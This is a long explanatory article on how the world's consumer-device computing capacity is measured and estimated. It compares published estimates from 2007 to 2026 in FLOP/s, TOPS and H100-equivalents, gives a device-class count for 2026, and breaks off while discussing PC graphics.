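# The aggregate computing capacity of the world's consumer devices

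## Units, precision and how a world total is built

The aggregate computing capacity of the world's consumer devices is the combined speed of the processors in people's phones, personal computers, game consoles and cars. There are billions of these devices, and most do very little for most of the day. Science projects have long used volunteers' idle machines. More recently, some researchers have asked whether the same machines could train AI models (set their parameters using large amounts of data) or run finished ones (inference). Specialized chips in data centers do most of that work now.

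*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an optimistic estimate of 9,278 exaFLOP/s for all smartphones sold from 2020 to 2024. An exaFLOP/s is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. The paper estimates that about 60,000 phones, working in parallel under ideal conditions, would match the 2,048 data-center chips that trained the language model DeepSeek-V3. The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on which processor inside the phone is counted, the number format, how long people keep their phones and how many phones are actually available. Some of these choices change the result by a factor of ten or more.

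### Operations, speeds and precision

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The FLOP is a unit of work, and speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. FLOP/s is often written as FLOPS, which is easy to mistake for the plural of FLOP. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s, and the prefixes peta, exa and zetta each multiply by another thousand.

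Neural networks use most of their operations to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying an M × N matrix by an N × K one takes 2 × M × N × K operations, because each step consists of one multiplication and one addition. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 256 one therefore takes 8.6 billion FLOP. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for this job on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a Qualcomm phone chip. The chip's neural processor took 1,884 microseconds, or about 4.6 trillion FLOP/s, and its graphics processor took 10,841 microseconds, or about 0.8 trillion FLOP/s.

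Both speeds fall well short of the chip's ratings. A rating is a peak speed, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. A program reaches it only if every unit has work on every tick. The peak is 2.8 trillion FLOP/s for the graphics processor and roughly 17 trillion for the neural processor. Chen and colleagues estimated the second figure because Qualcomm does not publish one at that precision. At those speeds, utilization, the share of the peak that a program achieves, was a little over a quarter on each processor. The best speeds they report in practice are about 1 trillion FLOP/s for the graphics processor and 10 trillion for the neural processor.

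Sustained speed, the speed a chip can hold for hours, can be lower still, because a hot phone slows itself down. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four phones with the screen off, cooling each battery below 28°C before every experiment. The paper reports no slowing from heat, so its measurements, cited below, describe cool phones.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number, usually 32, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser but lets the same circuits and memory handle more of them, so halving the bits often doubles the speed. Coarser numbers sometimes make results worse, but not always. When Cai and colleagues had a phone's neural processor handle a language model's intermediate results as 16-bit integers, speed more than doubled, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by between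 4.7% and 20.7%.

Makers of phone, PC and car chips usually quote TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and usually mean operations on 8-bit integers, which strictly are not FLOP. Vendors have no common test for TOPS and measure it under differing conditions. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats TOPS as a rough class of capability that does not allow direct comparison.

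### The H100-equivalent

The standard reference chip for data centers is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia lists it at 67 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At lower precision, special matrix circuits do the calculations, and the speed rises to about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures here are "dense" speeds, which are the ones to compare with other chips. Nvidia's page lists double these speeds, but the doubled figures apply only with sparsity, meaning that half the entries in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip.

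An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses any stock of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds only for chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic. One H100e stands for 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 990 trillion at 16 bits. A conversion is sound as long as both speeds are measured at the same precision.

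### One phone, three ratings

A modern phone chip contains three kinds of processor. The CPU runs the operating system and apps, and can do any kind of computation, but slowly. The GPU, originally designed for graphics, has hundreds of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. The neural processor, or NPU, does little besides multiply matrices at low precision, for tasks such as improving photos.

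For example, the iPhone 17 Pro, on sale since September 2025, has 768 arithmetic units in its GPU, according to the hardware review site Notebookcheck. Notebookcheck's *Apple A19 Pro* lists a clock of up to 1.62 billion ticks per second. At two operations per tick, the peak is 768 × 2 × 1.62 billion, or 2.49 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s. HMC-Tech's *Apple 6-Core A19 Pro Full Specs* lists the same figure and 4.98 trillion at 16 bits. The NPU, which Apple calls the Neural Engine, does about 35 TOPS, a figure that, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026), had not changed for three generations of chips.

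| Processor and precision | iPhone 17 Pro (trillion per second) | H100 (trillion per second) | Phones per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, 32-bit | 2.49 | 67 | 27 |
| GPU, 16-bit | 4.98 | 990 | 199 |
| NPU, 8-bit | 35 | 1,979 | 57 |

The phone's NPU rating is 14 times its 32-bit GPU rating. Anyone who multiplies phones by one number will get a world total 14 times larger than someone who uses the other, with no disagreement about the phones. (The 16-bit row is the shakiest. HMC-Tech is a minor database, and it lists twice the speed for a second 16-bit format, which would halve the 199.)

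Shen and colleagues used a method close to the top row to estimate that 60,000 phones would match 2,048 H100s. They rated the H100 at 59.3 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s and an iPhone at 2 trillion, so about 30 phones equaled one H100. Large language models train mostly on the 16-bit and 8-bit matrix circuits, where the H100 is some 15 to 30 times faster than at plain 32-bit. On the 16-bit row, matching the same 2,048 chips takes about 400,000 phones, even though these phones are newer than the ones Shen and colleagues assumed.

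The iPhone 18 Pro will widen the spread. Apple (2026) says its A20 Pro chip has double the AI processing power of the A19 Pro. That would put the NPU near 70 TOPS, though Apple states the gain as a multiple rather than in TOPS.

Measured speeds follow a similar ordering but are lower. On a Xiaomi 15, a 2024 flagship, Cai and colleagues measured under 0.4 TOPS from the CPU, 4.23 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s from the GPU and 16.15 TOPS at 8 bits from the NPU. Qualcomm had rated the previous generation's NPU at 34 TOPS and advertised the newer one as about 45% better. If that claim applies to TOPS, the newer NPU's rating would be near 49, about three times the measured figure. PC chips show the same ordering. For Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite, *T-MAN* (2025) gives 45 TOPS for the NPU, 4.6 trillion FLOP/s for the GPU and less than 1 TOPS for the CPU.

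The three ratings should not be added together, because they count different things, such as 2.49 trillion 32-bit operations and 35 trillion 8-bit ones. The processors also limit each other because they share a battery, a memory and a case through which they shed heat. Chen and colleagues found that making the GPU and NPU wait for each other can add around 400 microseconds each time, as long as some of the individual computations take. For the matrix multiplication described earlier, their scheduling software assigned the whole job to the NPU and left the GPU out. The CPU is not free for other work either, since it has to hand out tasks to the other two.

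Using two processors at once sometimes helps. Chen and colleagues built a system that splits work between the GPU and NPU, and it ran 1.34 to 6.02 times faster than single-processor alternatives. Some of that speedup comes from better software. When a language model is generating text, the gain comes mainly from reading data from memory faster, at about 60 gigabytes per second with two processors compared with 40 to 45 with one.

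The three are also becoming less distinct. Apple put matrix circuits into the A19 Pro's GPU, and TechSpot reports that the A20 Pro also has them in all six CPU cores. The sensible practice is to count only one processor per device and state the precision.

### Memory and network speed

Memory bandwidth can be a better measure of useful capacity than operations per second. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. The Xiaomi 15's CPU and GPU read at most 60 gigabytes per second, which limits them to about 17 tokens per second however fast their arithmetic is. When Cai and colleagues ran a model of this size on that phone, the best results were 13.2 tokens per second on the CPU, 12.7 on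 the GPU and 13.6 on the NPU. The NPU was only about 3% faster than the CPU, although its peak arithmetic speed is 40 times as high.

Reading a prompt is different because the chip can process many tokens for each pass through memory. The NPU read 1,021 tokens per second, and the CPU read at most 58. The NPU therefore makes the same phone 18 times faster or hardly faster at all, depending on the task. Software matters about as much. On the NPU of another phone, a OnePlus 15, one program for running language models read a prompt more than ten times faster than another, because the slower program didn't use the NPU's matrix circuits.

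The gap between an iPhone 17 Pro and an H100 depends on what is measured. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory to the phone's 12, about 7 times as much, and reads it at 3,350 gigabytes per second to the phone's 77, about 44 times as fast. Its 8-bit arithmetic is 57 times as fast. The gap is much larger in the connection to other chips. H100s in one server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second, while a home connection of 100 megabits per second carries 0.0125 gigabytes per second, about 72,000 times less. A model too big for one device's memory has to be split across several, and the connection between them then limits how fast it runs. This is a large part of why training over the ordinary internet is hard.

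### From one device to a world total

The general formula is short:

**total capacity = sum over device classes of (units in use × speed per unit)**

The classes might be phones, PCs, consoles and cars, or finer groups such as phones by brand and year. The inputs are hard to get right. Shen and colleagues grouped phones by brand. For 2020, they multiplied 255.5 million Samsung phones by the midpoint of a range of 1.20 to 1.53 trillion FLOP/s per phone to get 349 exaFLOP/s. This is probably too high, because the range excludes the cheap models that Samsung also sells in large numbers.

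Their total also counts sales, but the formula requires the installed base, which is the number of devices in use at a given date. Cumulative sales include phones that have since been broken, recycled or left unused. If sales are steady, the installed base is roughly yearly sales times average lifetime, so sales of 1 billion phones a year, each kept for four years, give 4 billion in use.

The total depends on how long phones are assumed to last. Shen and colleagues put the capacity of phones sold in 2020 at 817 exaFLOP/s, and that of phones sold in the next four years at 1,637, 1,788, 2,278 and 2,758. The total is 9,278 exaFLOP/s if phones from all five years are counted, 8,461 if every phone is gone after four years, 6,824 after three and 5,036 after two. A shorter lifetime reduces total capacity less than it reduces the number of phones, because the oldest phones are also the slowest. Phones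 from 2020 were a quarter of those sold from 2020 to 2023 but only an eighth of the capacity.

Data-center totals also start from sales. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold since 2022 by dividing its revenue by the average price of each model. It puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, but sales have grown so fast that the older chips hardly affect the total. It leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs and its chips for self-driving cars, so the consumer total can include them without double counting.

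### From rated to effective capacity

The formula gives rated capacity, which is the installed base times the maker's peak speed. Nobody can use all of it. Idle capacity is the part that owners are not using and that powered, connected devices could supply. Harvested capacity is the part of idle capacity that projects have put to shared use. Effective capacity is what remains of harvested capacity after losses from slow links, small memories, devices that drop out mid-task and imperfect use of the chip.

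As an invented example in round numbers, suppose a billion phones have NPUs that do 20 TOPS each. Together they can do 20 billion trillion 8-bit operations per second, a rated capacity of about 10 million H100e. If each phone spends six hours a day plugged in, on Wi-Fi and unused, the idle capacity averaged over the day is a quarter of that, or 2.5 million H100e. If one owner in a thousand installs the software that lends out the phone, the harvest is 2,500 H100e. After various losses that total four fifths of the harvest, the effective capacity is 500 H100e.

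Both 10 million and 500 H100e are correct figures for these phones, but each must be compared with a data-center figure from the same step of the calculation, because data-center chips also run below their peak. The 10 million is a rated capacity and can be compared with the rated capacity of data centers, while the 500 should be compared with what H100s achieve on the same job.

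## Published estimates of the world's computing stock, 2007 to 2026

Few researchers have estimated the rated capacity of all the world's computers. Their estimates range from 6.4 exa-operations per second (6.4 billion billion) for 2007 to as much as a million exa-operations per second for 2014, and the one guess for 2026 falls between the two. Faster computers explain only part of this range. Much of the rest comes from differences in which chips the researchers counted, how they defined an operation, and whether they started from numbers of devices or dollar amounts.

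### Counting devices: 2007

The only full inventory ends in 2007. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second that year. They applied the formula from the previous section to each kind of machine for every year from 1986, counting older machines still in use at their original speeds. For countries without data, they used one average profile for the rich countries of the OECD and another for the rest of the world.

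"General-purpose" here means that the user decides what the machine computes. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) attributes 66% of the 2007 total to PCs, 25% to game consoles, 6% to mobile phones and handheld organizers, and 3% to servers and mainframes. Supercomputers had about 0.3%. So roughly 97% of the capacity was in the kinds of machine that people buy for themselves, although many of the PCs were in offices.

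The mix of devices had changed quickly. Pocket calculators had 41% of general-purpose capacity in 1986, and PCs had 86% in 2000. Phones were numerous by 2007 but slow. Hilbert and López counted 3.4 billion of them and estimated their total capacity at 0.37 exa-instructions per second, or about 110 million instructions per second each.

An instruction is a single command in a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Hilbert and López used speeds in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) from Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program from the 1980s that does no floating-point arithmetic. They say the unit favors some computer designs over others, but they chose it because statistics in MIPS were widely available for the 1980s and 1990s. They also consider their computing figures less solid than their figures for storage and communication.

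There is no fixed conversion rate between instructions and FLOP. Later authors mostly count one instruction as one FLOP, which is a tolerable approximation for a PC processor of 2007 but a poor one for a modern graphics or neural processor, where one instruction can start hundreds of multiplications.

Hilbert and López also published a much larger total for the same year, 196 exa-instructions per second, or about 2 × 10^20. This total adds "application-specific" chips, whose logic the user cannot change. They counted microcontrollers, which run things like microwave ovens and parts of cars; digital signal processors, found in phones, cameras and modems; and GPUs. Together these chips provided 190 exa-instructions per second, 97% of it from GPUs. General-purpose computers made up only 3% of the total.

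The larger figure is much less certain than the smaller one. Hilbert and López call this part of their inventory the least complete, and a rough number was enough for their main aim, which was to show that application-specific chips had more capacity than general-purpose ones. But GPUs account for about 94% of the 196 exa, so the world total depends almost entirely on how many GPUs they counted and how they converted GPU speeds from FLOP/s into MIPS. By their figures, the GPUs of 2007 were together 29 times as fast as all the world's general-purpose computers.

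Which total to use depends on the comparison. The 6.4 exa total is more relevant to someone who wanted to borrow computing time in 2007, because few programs other than graphics ran on GPUs then. GPUs now do much general computing, including AI, so the 196 exa total is more comparable to later estimates.

Both totals are rated capacities. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (López and Hilbert, 2012) describes the computing figures as maximum installed capacity. It estimates use separately by multiplying the capacity of each kind of general-purpose machine by the share of the day that people spent on it, which gives 6% to 9% of installed capacity. This is an upper limit on the work done, since a PC is mostly idle even while someone is typing on it. Servers and supercomputers run for more hours, so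 their combined share rises from about 3% of installed capacity to 15% of capacity in use.

Hilbert has since listed updates to the storage and telecommunication figures, but none for computing. Several later estimates use the 2007 figures or the accompanying growth rates for 1986 to 2007, which were 61% a year for general-purpose computers and 86% for application-specific chips.

### Counting dollars: 2014 to 2023

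In February 2014 Vipul Naik compiled research notes on the distribution of computing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. Naik guessed that all the world's computers could do 10,000 to 1,000,000 exaFLOP/s at full capacity, and that they were doing a hundredth of that, 100 to 10,000 exaFLOP/s. Naik added that running them all at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

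The low end is what continued growth would have produced. The 190 exa of application-specific chips in 2007, growing 86% a year, would have reached 11,000 to 15,000 exa by early 2014. The high end is harder to defend, and a misreading may have contributed to it. Naik took the 6.4 exa to be the computing people actually did in 2007, but it was the installed capacity. The notes also cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that home computers use 0.1% to 1% of their capacity. Growing the 6.4 exa at Naik's rate for seven years and then dividing by Kurzweil's percentages gives 16,000 to 160,000 exa, but this counts idle capacity twice, because the 6.4 exa already includes it.

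The research group AI Impacts compared Naik's range with the size of the world economy. Its *Global computing capacity* gives a price of about $3 per billion FLOP/s for the cheapest hardware of April 2015, or $3 billion per exaFLOP/s. If hardware lasts three years, maintaining a stock of 10,000 to 1,000,000 exaFLOP/s costs $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year. World output was about $80 trillion, so even Naik's low end would have taken an implausible 13% of it. Grace (2016), who summarized the work for AI Impacts, allowed for two more years of growth and found that computers would have made up an equally implausible 40% to 4,000% of everything people owned.

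AI Impacts then estimated capacity from hardware spending, which it put at $300 billion to $1,500 billion for 2015. The range is wide because the market figures conflict. The data company Statista reported $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. At $3 billion per exaFLOP/s, one year's spending buys 100 to 500 exaFLOP/s, and three years' spending buys 300 to 1,500. AI Impacts thought the true figure was probably lower, by less than a factor of four, because earlier years' purchases were smaller and much hardware isn't the cheapest available. It therefore widened the range to 75 to 1,500 exaFLOP/s.

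The bottom of this range was well below the 196 exa that Hilbert and López had found for 2007. AI Impacts judged that the world's stock was unlikely to have shrunk and raised the low end to match. Its final estimate for the end of 2015 was 200 to 1,500 exaFLOP/s (2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21).

The stock had grown by a factor of between 1 and 7.5 since 2007, or 0% to 25% a year, after two decades of annual growth at 61% and 86%. Grace could not explain the slowdown. AI Impacts suggested that prices were falling more slowly, or that people had begun to spend less on hardware.

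The 0% reflects AI Impacts' choice to set the floor of its range at the 2007 level. The 25% is a finding, but it rests on two prices that seem inconsistent. To check that the 2007 stock was affordable, AI Impacts used a price of $5 per billion instructions per second, which valued the stock at about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of world output. Its 2015 price was $3 per billion FLOP/s. Together, these prices would imply that computing became only 40% cheaper in eight years. With so small a fall in price, the stock could hardly grow unless spending soared, so the puzzle was already in the inputs.

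The 2007 total could also be too high. If the conversion for GPUs overstated their capacity tenfold, the true total was about 30 exa. The stock would then have grown by between 10% and 55% a year to reach the unadjusted 2015 range of 75 to 1,500 exa, and growth in the upper part of that range would not be very puzzling. Nobody has shown that the conversion was wrong by that much, but the two totals count different operations and come from different methods, so they are weak evidence that growth in the world's computing slowed. AI Impacts now labels its 2015 page out of date and possibly inaccurate even for that year.

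(A reader's comment under the same page gives 15 to 30 exaFLOP/s for November 2021, which would mean that the stock had collapsed. The commenter started from 2.5 trillion FLOP/s for a laptop but then entered 3 billion per computer, a thousandfold slip. With 3 trillion, the commenter's 4 billion personal computers come to 12,000 exaFLOP/s instead of 12.)

AI Impacts' next estimate, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (3 April 2023), covers only GPUs and TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. Its best guess for GPUs is 3,950 exaFLOP/s (3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s) at 32-bit precision, with a range of 1,400 to 7,710 exaFLOP/s. TPUs add about 29 exaFLOP/s, less than 1% of the total.

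The method is again spending divided by price, but with better data. For each year, AI Impacts multiplied the size of the GPU market by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought, then by the share of that year's GPUs still working. Market sizes came from consulting firms. The price trend came from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which covers 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. AI Impacts had mostly anecdotal evidence about lifespans and assumed an average of six years. It assumed three years for the low estimate, about what researchers found for GPUs in data centers, and for the high estimate it assumed that every GPU since 2010 still worked.

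It isn't clear which GPUs the market figures include, because the consulting firms keep their methods behind paywalls, and this matters a great deal for consumer devices. A sample from one report mentions integrated GPUs, which are built into a larger chip, and lists revenue from Apple. AI Impacts took this as a sign of broad coverage, but warned that the total could be far too low if the reports covered only GPUs sold separately. Even if the revenue includes phones, the prices are for chips made by PC and server suppliers. AI Impacts also doesn't separate consumers' GPUs from those in data centers.

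The figure of 3,950 exaFLOP/s implies growth of between 14% and 51% a year from the end-2015 range, and about 21% a year from the 196 exa of 2007. So the better data still show a slowdown since 2007, and the doubts about the 2007 figure still apply.

### Counting phones: 2020 to 2024

Shen and colleagues returned to counting devices and estimated 9,278 exaFLOP/s for five years of smartphone sales. Their total is hard to reconcile with the GPU estimate, because the phones sold from 2020 to 2022 alone come to 4,242 exaFLOP/s, more than AI Impacts estimated for all the world's GPUs in early 2023. The market reports may well miss most phone GPUs, since a phone's GPU is part of a larger chip and has no separate price, but the phone total is also too high.

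The paper's figures for phones sold in 2024 are inconsistent. The text gives a total of 2,758 exaFLOP/s and an average of 1.38 trillion FLOP/s per phone, which implies 2.0 billion phones, but the appendix lists shipments of 1.223 billion. The same calculation for 2020 implies 1.7 billion phones, compared with shipments of 1.265 billion.

The total comes from the appendix, where the average phone of 2024 works out at 2.26 trillion FLOP/s rather than 1.38 trillion. The average is higher there because Shen and colleagues rated every Samsung phone at 3.38 to 3.41 trillion FLOP/s and every Xiaomi and OPPO phone at 3.38 to 4.95 trillion. These three brands shipped 40% of the year's phones and account for 69% of those phones' combined capacity. The ratings make the average Samsung phone about 60% faster than the average iPhone, which can't be right, because Samsung sells so many cheap phones.

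The ratings were also not like for like from year to year. Samsung's range for 2022 was 0.49 to 2.01 trillion FLOP/s, which evidently includes slower models. Its range for 2023 was 2.01 to 2.77, so the slowest phone was as fast as the fastest one in the 2022 range. Samsung's contribution rose from 322 to 758 exaFLOP/s between 2022 and 2024 although it shipped fewer phones, and this increase accounts for almost half of the growth in the world total over those two years.

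If the phones of the three brands were on average as fast as iPhones, the corrected total for 2024 would be about 1,900 exaFLOP/s. If they were only as fast as the phones that Shen and colleagues group under "others", it would be about 1,300. Multiplying the average speed in the text by actual shipments gives 1,690, which is probably nearer the truth than 2,758. If the other years are too high by similar proportions, the five-year total falls from 9,278 to between 5,700 and 6,900 exaFLOP/s. Shen and colleagues describe their figure as "a reliable lower bound", but it is closer to an upper bound.

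Their claim that 30 iPhones match one H100 depends on the H100's slow 32-bit speed. At 16 bits, one H100 matches about 250 iPhone 16s, the model they had in mind, if the phone's GPU runs twice as fast as at 32 bits, and about 500 if it runs no faster.

The choice of precision affects the conversion to H100s more than all the errors in the phone count. At 59.3 trillion FLOP/s per H100, the phones' 9,278 exaFLOP/s equals 156 million H100s. At 16-bit precision, the phones equal 19 million H100s if every phone doubles its speed and 9 million if none does.

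### A guess for 2026

The latest figure comes from the economist Brad DeLong, who wondered how much of the world's computing power he had at home. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, DeLong (2026) rated his Apple Mac Studio desktop at 100 TOPS and guessed that the world has perhaps 10^10 TOPS, or 10,000 exa-operations per second at 8 bits. He put about 4 × 10^8 TOPS of this in data centers and other professional systems that run hard most of the time, and the rest in phones and personal computers that are mostly idle.

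DeLong presents these figures as guesses and supports the total mainly by saying that it seems about right to him. The total equals 1 TOPS per person in a world of 10 billion people, which is low even for consumer devices alone. The neural processor in an iPhone 17 Pro is rated at 35 TOPS, so about 290 million phones with that chip would match the world total. Apple shipped 226 million iPhones in 2024, according to Shen and colleagues' appendix.

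DeLong's estimate for data centers is much further off. He puts all the world's heavily used computers at 4 × 10^8 TOPS, the capacity of about 200,000 H100s at 1,979 TOPS each. Epoch AI's count of AI chips is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, or roughly 4 × 10^10 TOPS. That is a hundred times DeLong's figure for data centers and four times his total.

DeLong also quotes a rough count of 25 to 30 exaFLOP/s for supercomputers and public clouds in 2023. If he based his guess on that count, it would be too low, because the count uses 64-bit operations, which chips perform far more slowly than lower-precision ones, and because AI chips have multiplied since 2023. His historical baseline is also low. He gives Hilbert and López's level for 2006 as 10^5 TOPS, or 0.1 exa, but their general-purpose figure for 2007 is 6.4 exa.

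DeLong's conclusions from this guess don't hold up either. He estimates that the world could do 20 times as much useful computing if every machine were busy, which is 10^10 TOPS divided by the 5 × 10^8 TOPS he elsewhere assumes to be in intensive use. AI chips alone provide 4 × 10^10 TOPS, so the ratio would have to be recalculated from a proper count of consumer devices. He writes that 500 people with machines like his could do 1% of the world's computing work, but by his own numbers it would take 50,000. Early in the post he places most of the world's capacity outside people's homes, but later he places it in their pockets and on their desks.

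### Why the estimates differ

One exa-operation per second equals a million TOPS. Readers need the table's column on the kind of operation to compare the numbers, because no single factor converts one kind into another.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Kind of operation | Exa-operations per second | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | General-purpose computers | Instructions | 6.4 | Leaves out GPUs |
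| Hilbert and López | 2007 | The same plus GPUs and embedded chips | Instructions, partly converted from FLOP | 196 | About 94% is GPUs, so it depends on one conversion |
| Naik | Early 2014 | All computers | FLOP, precision not stated | 10,000–1,000,000 | Unaffordable |
| AI Impacts | End of 2015 | All computers | FLOP, precision not stated | 200–1,500 | Low end copied from 2007; doubtful price |
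| AI Impacts | Early 2023 | GPUs and TPUs | FLOP, nearly all 32-bit | 3,980 (1,410–7,770) | May miss most phone GPUs |
| Shen and colleagues | Sales 2020–2024 | Smartphones | 32-bit FLOP | 9,278 | Rates many cheap phones as flagships |
| DeLong | 2026 | All computers | 8-bit operations | 10,000 | AI chips alone exceed it about fourfold |

The choice of which chips to count makes the most visible difference. Hilbert and López give two world totals for the same year, and the second is 30 times the first because it includes GPUs. The kind of operation counted can matter about as much, since a chip's 8-bit rating can be 14 to 30 times its 32-bit one. Shen and colleagues' estimate for phones would be several times higher in DeLong's unit, even though the last two rows of the table look almost equal.

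Estimates based on spending rather than device counts can miss chips that have no price of their own, including nearly all those inside a phone. But spending data set a limit that device counts don't, and that limit ruled out Naik's range.

The table gives little information about the consumer share. Shen and colleagues cover only phones, and the two AI Impacts estimates combine homes, offices and data centers. Only Hilbert and López divided the whole stock by type of device, but for a year when the average phone performed about 110 million instructions per second.

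## A count by device: phones, PCs, consoles and vehicles

The phones, tablets, PCs, game consoles and self-driving computers in use in late 2026 have a combined rated capacity of roughly 93,000 exa-operations per second at 8 bits, or 47 million H100e. At 32 bits, the figure is about 12,300 exaFLOP/s. Both are central values in wide ranges. The 8-bit total is 15 million H100e if every input is at its low value and 107 million if every input is at its high value.

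The count includes one processor per device. This is the GPU for 32-bit speed and the processor with the highest rating for 8-bit speed, which is usually the NPU in a phone and the graphics card in a gaming PC. The table gives a low, central and high value for each input.

| Device class | In use (millions) | 32-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (TOPS) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5,000 / 6,500 / 7,500 | 0.6 / 1.0 / 1.4 | 3 / 8 / 15 | Number and 32-bit speed partly sourced; 8-bit speed assumed |
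| Tablets | 500 / 800 / 1,100 | 0.6 / 1.0 / 1.4 | 3 / 8 / 15 | Assumed |
| PCs with integrated graphics | 1,050 / 1,250 / 1,600 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.8 | 3 / 6 / 12 | Assumed |
| PCs with gaming GPUs | 150 / 250 / 400 | 6 / 10 / 14 | 40 / 80 / 130 | Assumed |
| Consoles | 175 / 245 / 310 | 5.6 / 5.1 / 4.9 | 9 / 14 / 20 | 32-bit speeds from makers' specifications; the rest assumed |
| Teslas | 9.5 | 0.6 | 200 | Number and 8-bit speed mostly sourced; 32-bit speed assumed |
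| Other cars with large driving computers | 3 / 6 / 10 | 3 / 5 / 8 | 150 / 250 / 400 | Assumed |

(The average console gets slower as the count rises because most of the extra machines are old Nintendo Switches.)

### Phones and tablets

*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) cites another work's figure of over 6.5 billion smartphones. According to Shen and colleagues, makers ship about 1.24 billion phones a year. At that rate, the average phone would have to last 5.2 years for 6.5 billion to be in use, including any time with a second owner, which is rather long but possible. The low and high values here are 5.0 billion, which assumes a four-year life, and 7.5 billion, which assumes six years.

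Apple is the only large maker whose own count is used in the estimate. In January 2026 Apple reported more than 2.5 billion active devices. According to 9to5Mac, this total includes Macs and other products as well as iPhones, and had risen by 150 million in each of the two previous years. Apple shipped 226 million iPhones in 2024, which is 76 million more than the annual increase in active devices. At least that many Apple devices must go out of use every year, and probably far more, since Apple also sells tablets, computers and watches.

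If iPhones last as long as other phones, 5.2 years, about 1.2 billion of them are in use, a little under half of Apple's count. People probably keep them longer, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about speed.

The 32-bit speed of phones in use depends on their age. If sales are steady and phones last about five years, the average phone in use in late 2026 was new in 2024. Shen and colleagues give an average of 1.38 trillion FLOP/s for phones made in 2024, up from 0.48 trillion in 2020. Correcting for the cheap phones that they rated as flagships lowers the 2024 average to as little as 1.06 trillion. The central value is therefore 1.0 trillion, and the high value is 1.4 trillion, based on the uncorrected average. The low value of 0.6 trillion is an assumption, in case even the corrected average overstates the speed of cheap phones.

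Using a flagship device's performance in place of these averages would overstate the total. The iPhone 17 Pro's GPU is rated at 2.49 trillion FLOP/s, and multiplying that by 6.5 billion phones would give 16,000 exaFLOP/s, two and a half times the central estimate for phones.

The spread between cheap and expensive phones is wider still at 8 bits, because many cheap phones have a weak NPU or none. No published average exists to start from, so the central value comes from dividing phones into three groups:

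- 1.2 billion iPhones at 20 TOPS each, since recent models have a rating of 35 and older ones less, would supply 24,000 exa-operations per second.
- 800 million fast Android phones at 25 TOPS would supply 20,000.
- The other 4.5 billion phones, at 2 TOPS, would supply 9,000.

The phones total 53,000 exa-operations per second, an average of about 8 TOPS each. Fewer than a third of them supply more than four fifths of that capacity, so a project that borrowed phones for computing could reach most of it by recruiting only owners of recent, expensive models.

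The 2 TOPS figure for ordinary phones is the least reliable in the count. If those 4.5 billion phones averaged 10 TOPS, the average for all phones would rise to about 14. If instead the average iPhone had 10 TOPS, half as many Android phones were fast as assumed here, and the rest had almost no NPU capacity, the average would fall to about 3.

Tablets use similar chips to phones, so this estimate uses the same speeds for both. The central figure of 800 million tablets is an assumption, and about half of them would be iPads. With 1.2 billion iPhones and perhaps 150 million Macs, that would leave about 750 million of Apple's 2.5 billion devices as watches, television boxes and other products. Watches, televisions and smart speakers are numerous, but their processors are so slow that they would probably add only about 1 percent to the total.

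### Personal computers

Most PCs have only integrated graphics, a small built-in GPU. A minority have a gaming GPU, a separate chip that has its own memory and uses much more power. The two kinds need separate counts because their speeds differ so much.

Published specifications show that peak graphics speed varies widely among PCs. Intel's UHD 620, a graphics processor common in laptops from around 2018, has 192 arithmetic units running at about 1.1 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 0.42 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060, a mid-priced gaming card from 2021, has 3,584 units running at 1.78 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 12.7 trillion, about 30 times that of the UHD 620.

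Integrated graphics have since improved a great deal. Intel's later Iris Xe reaches about 2 trillion FLOP/s, and the GPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite reaches 4.6 trillion. Gaming PCs also vary, and the GeForce GTX 1650, a cheap card from 2019, has a peak of only 3 trillion. The averages used here, 1 trillion for integrated graphics and 10 trillion for gaming GPUs, are judgments that allow for the mix of old and new machines.

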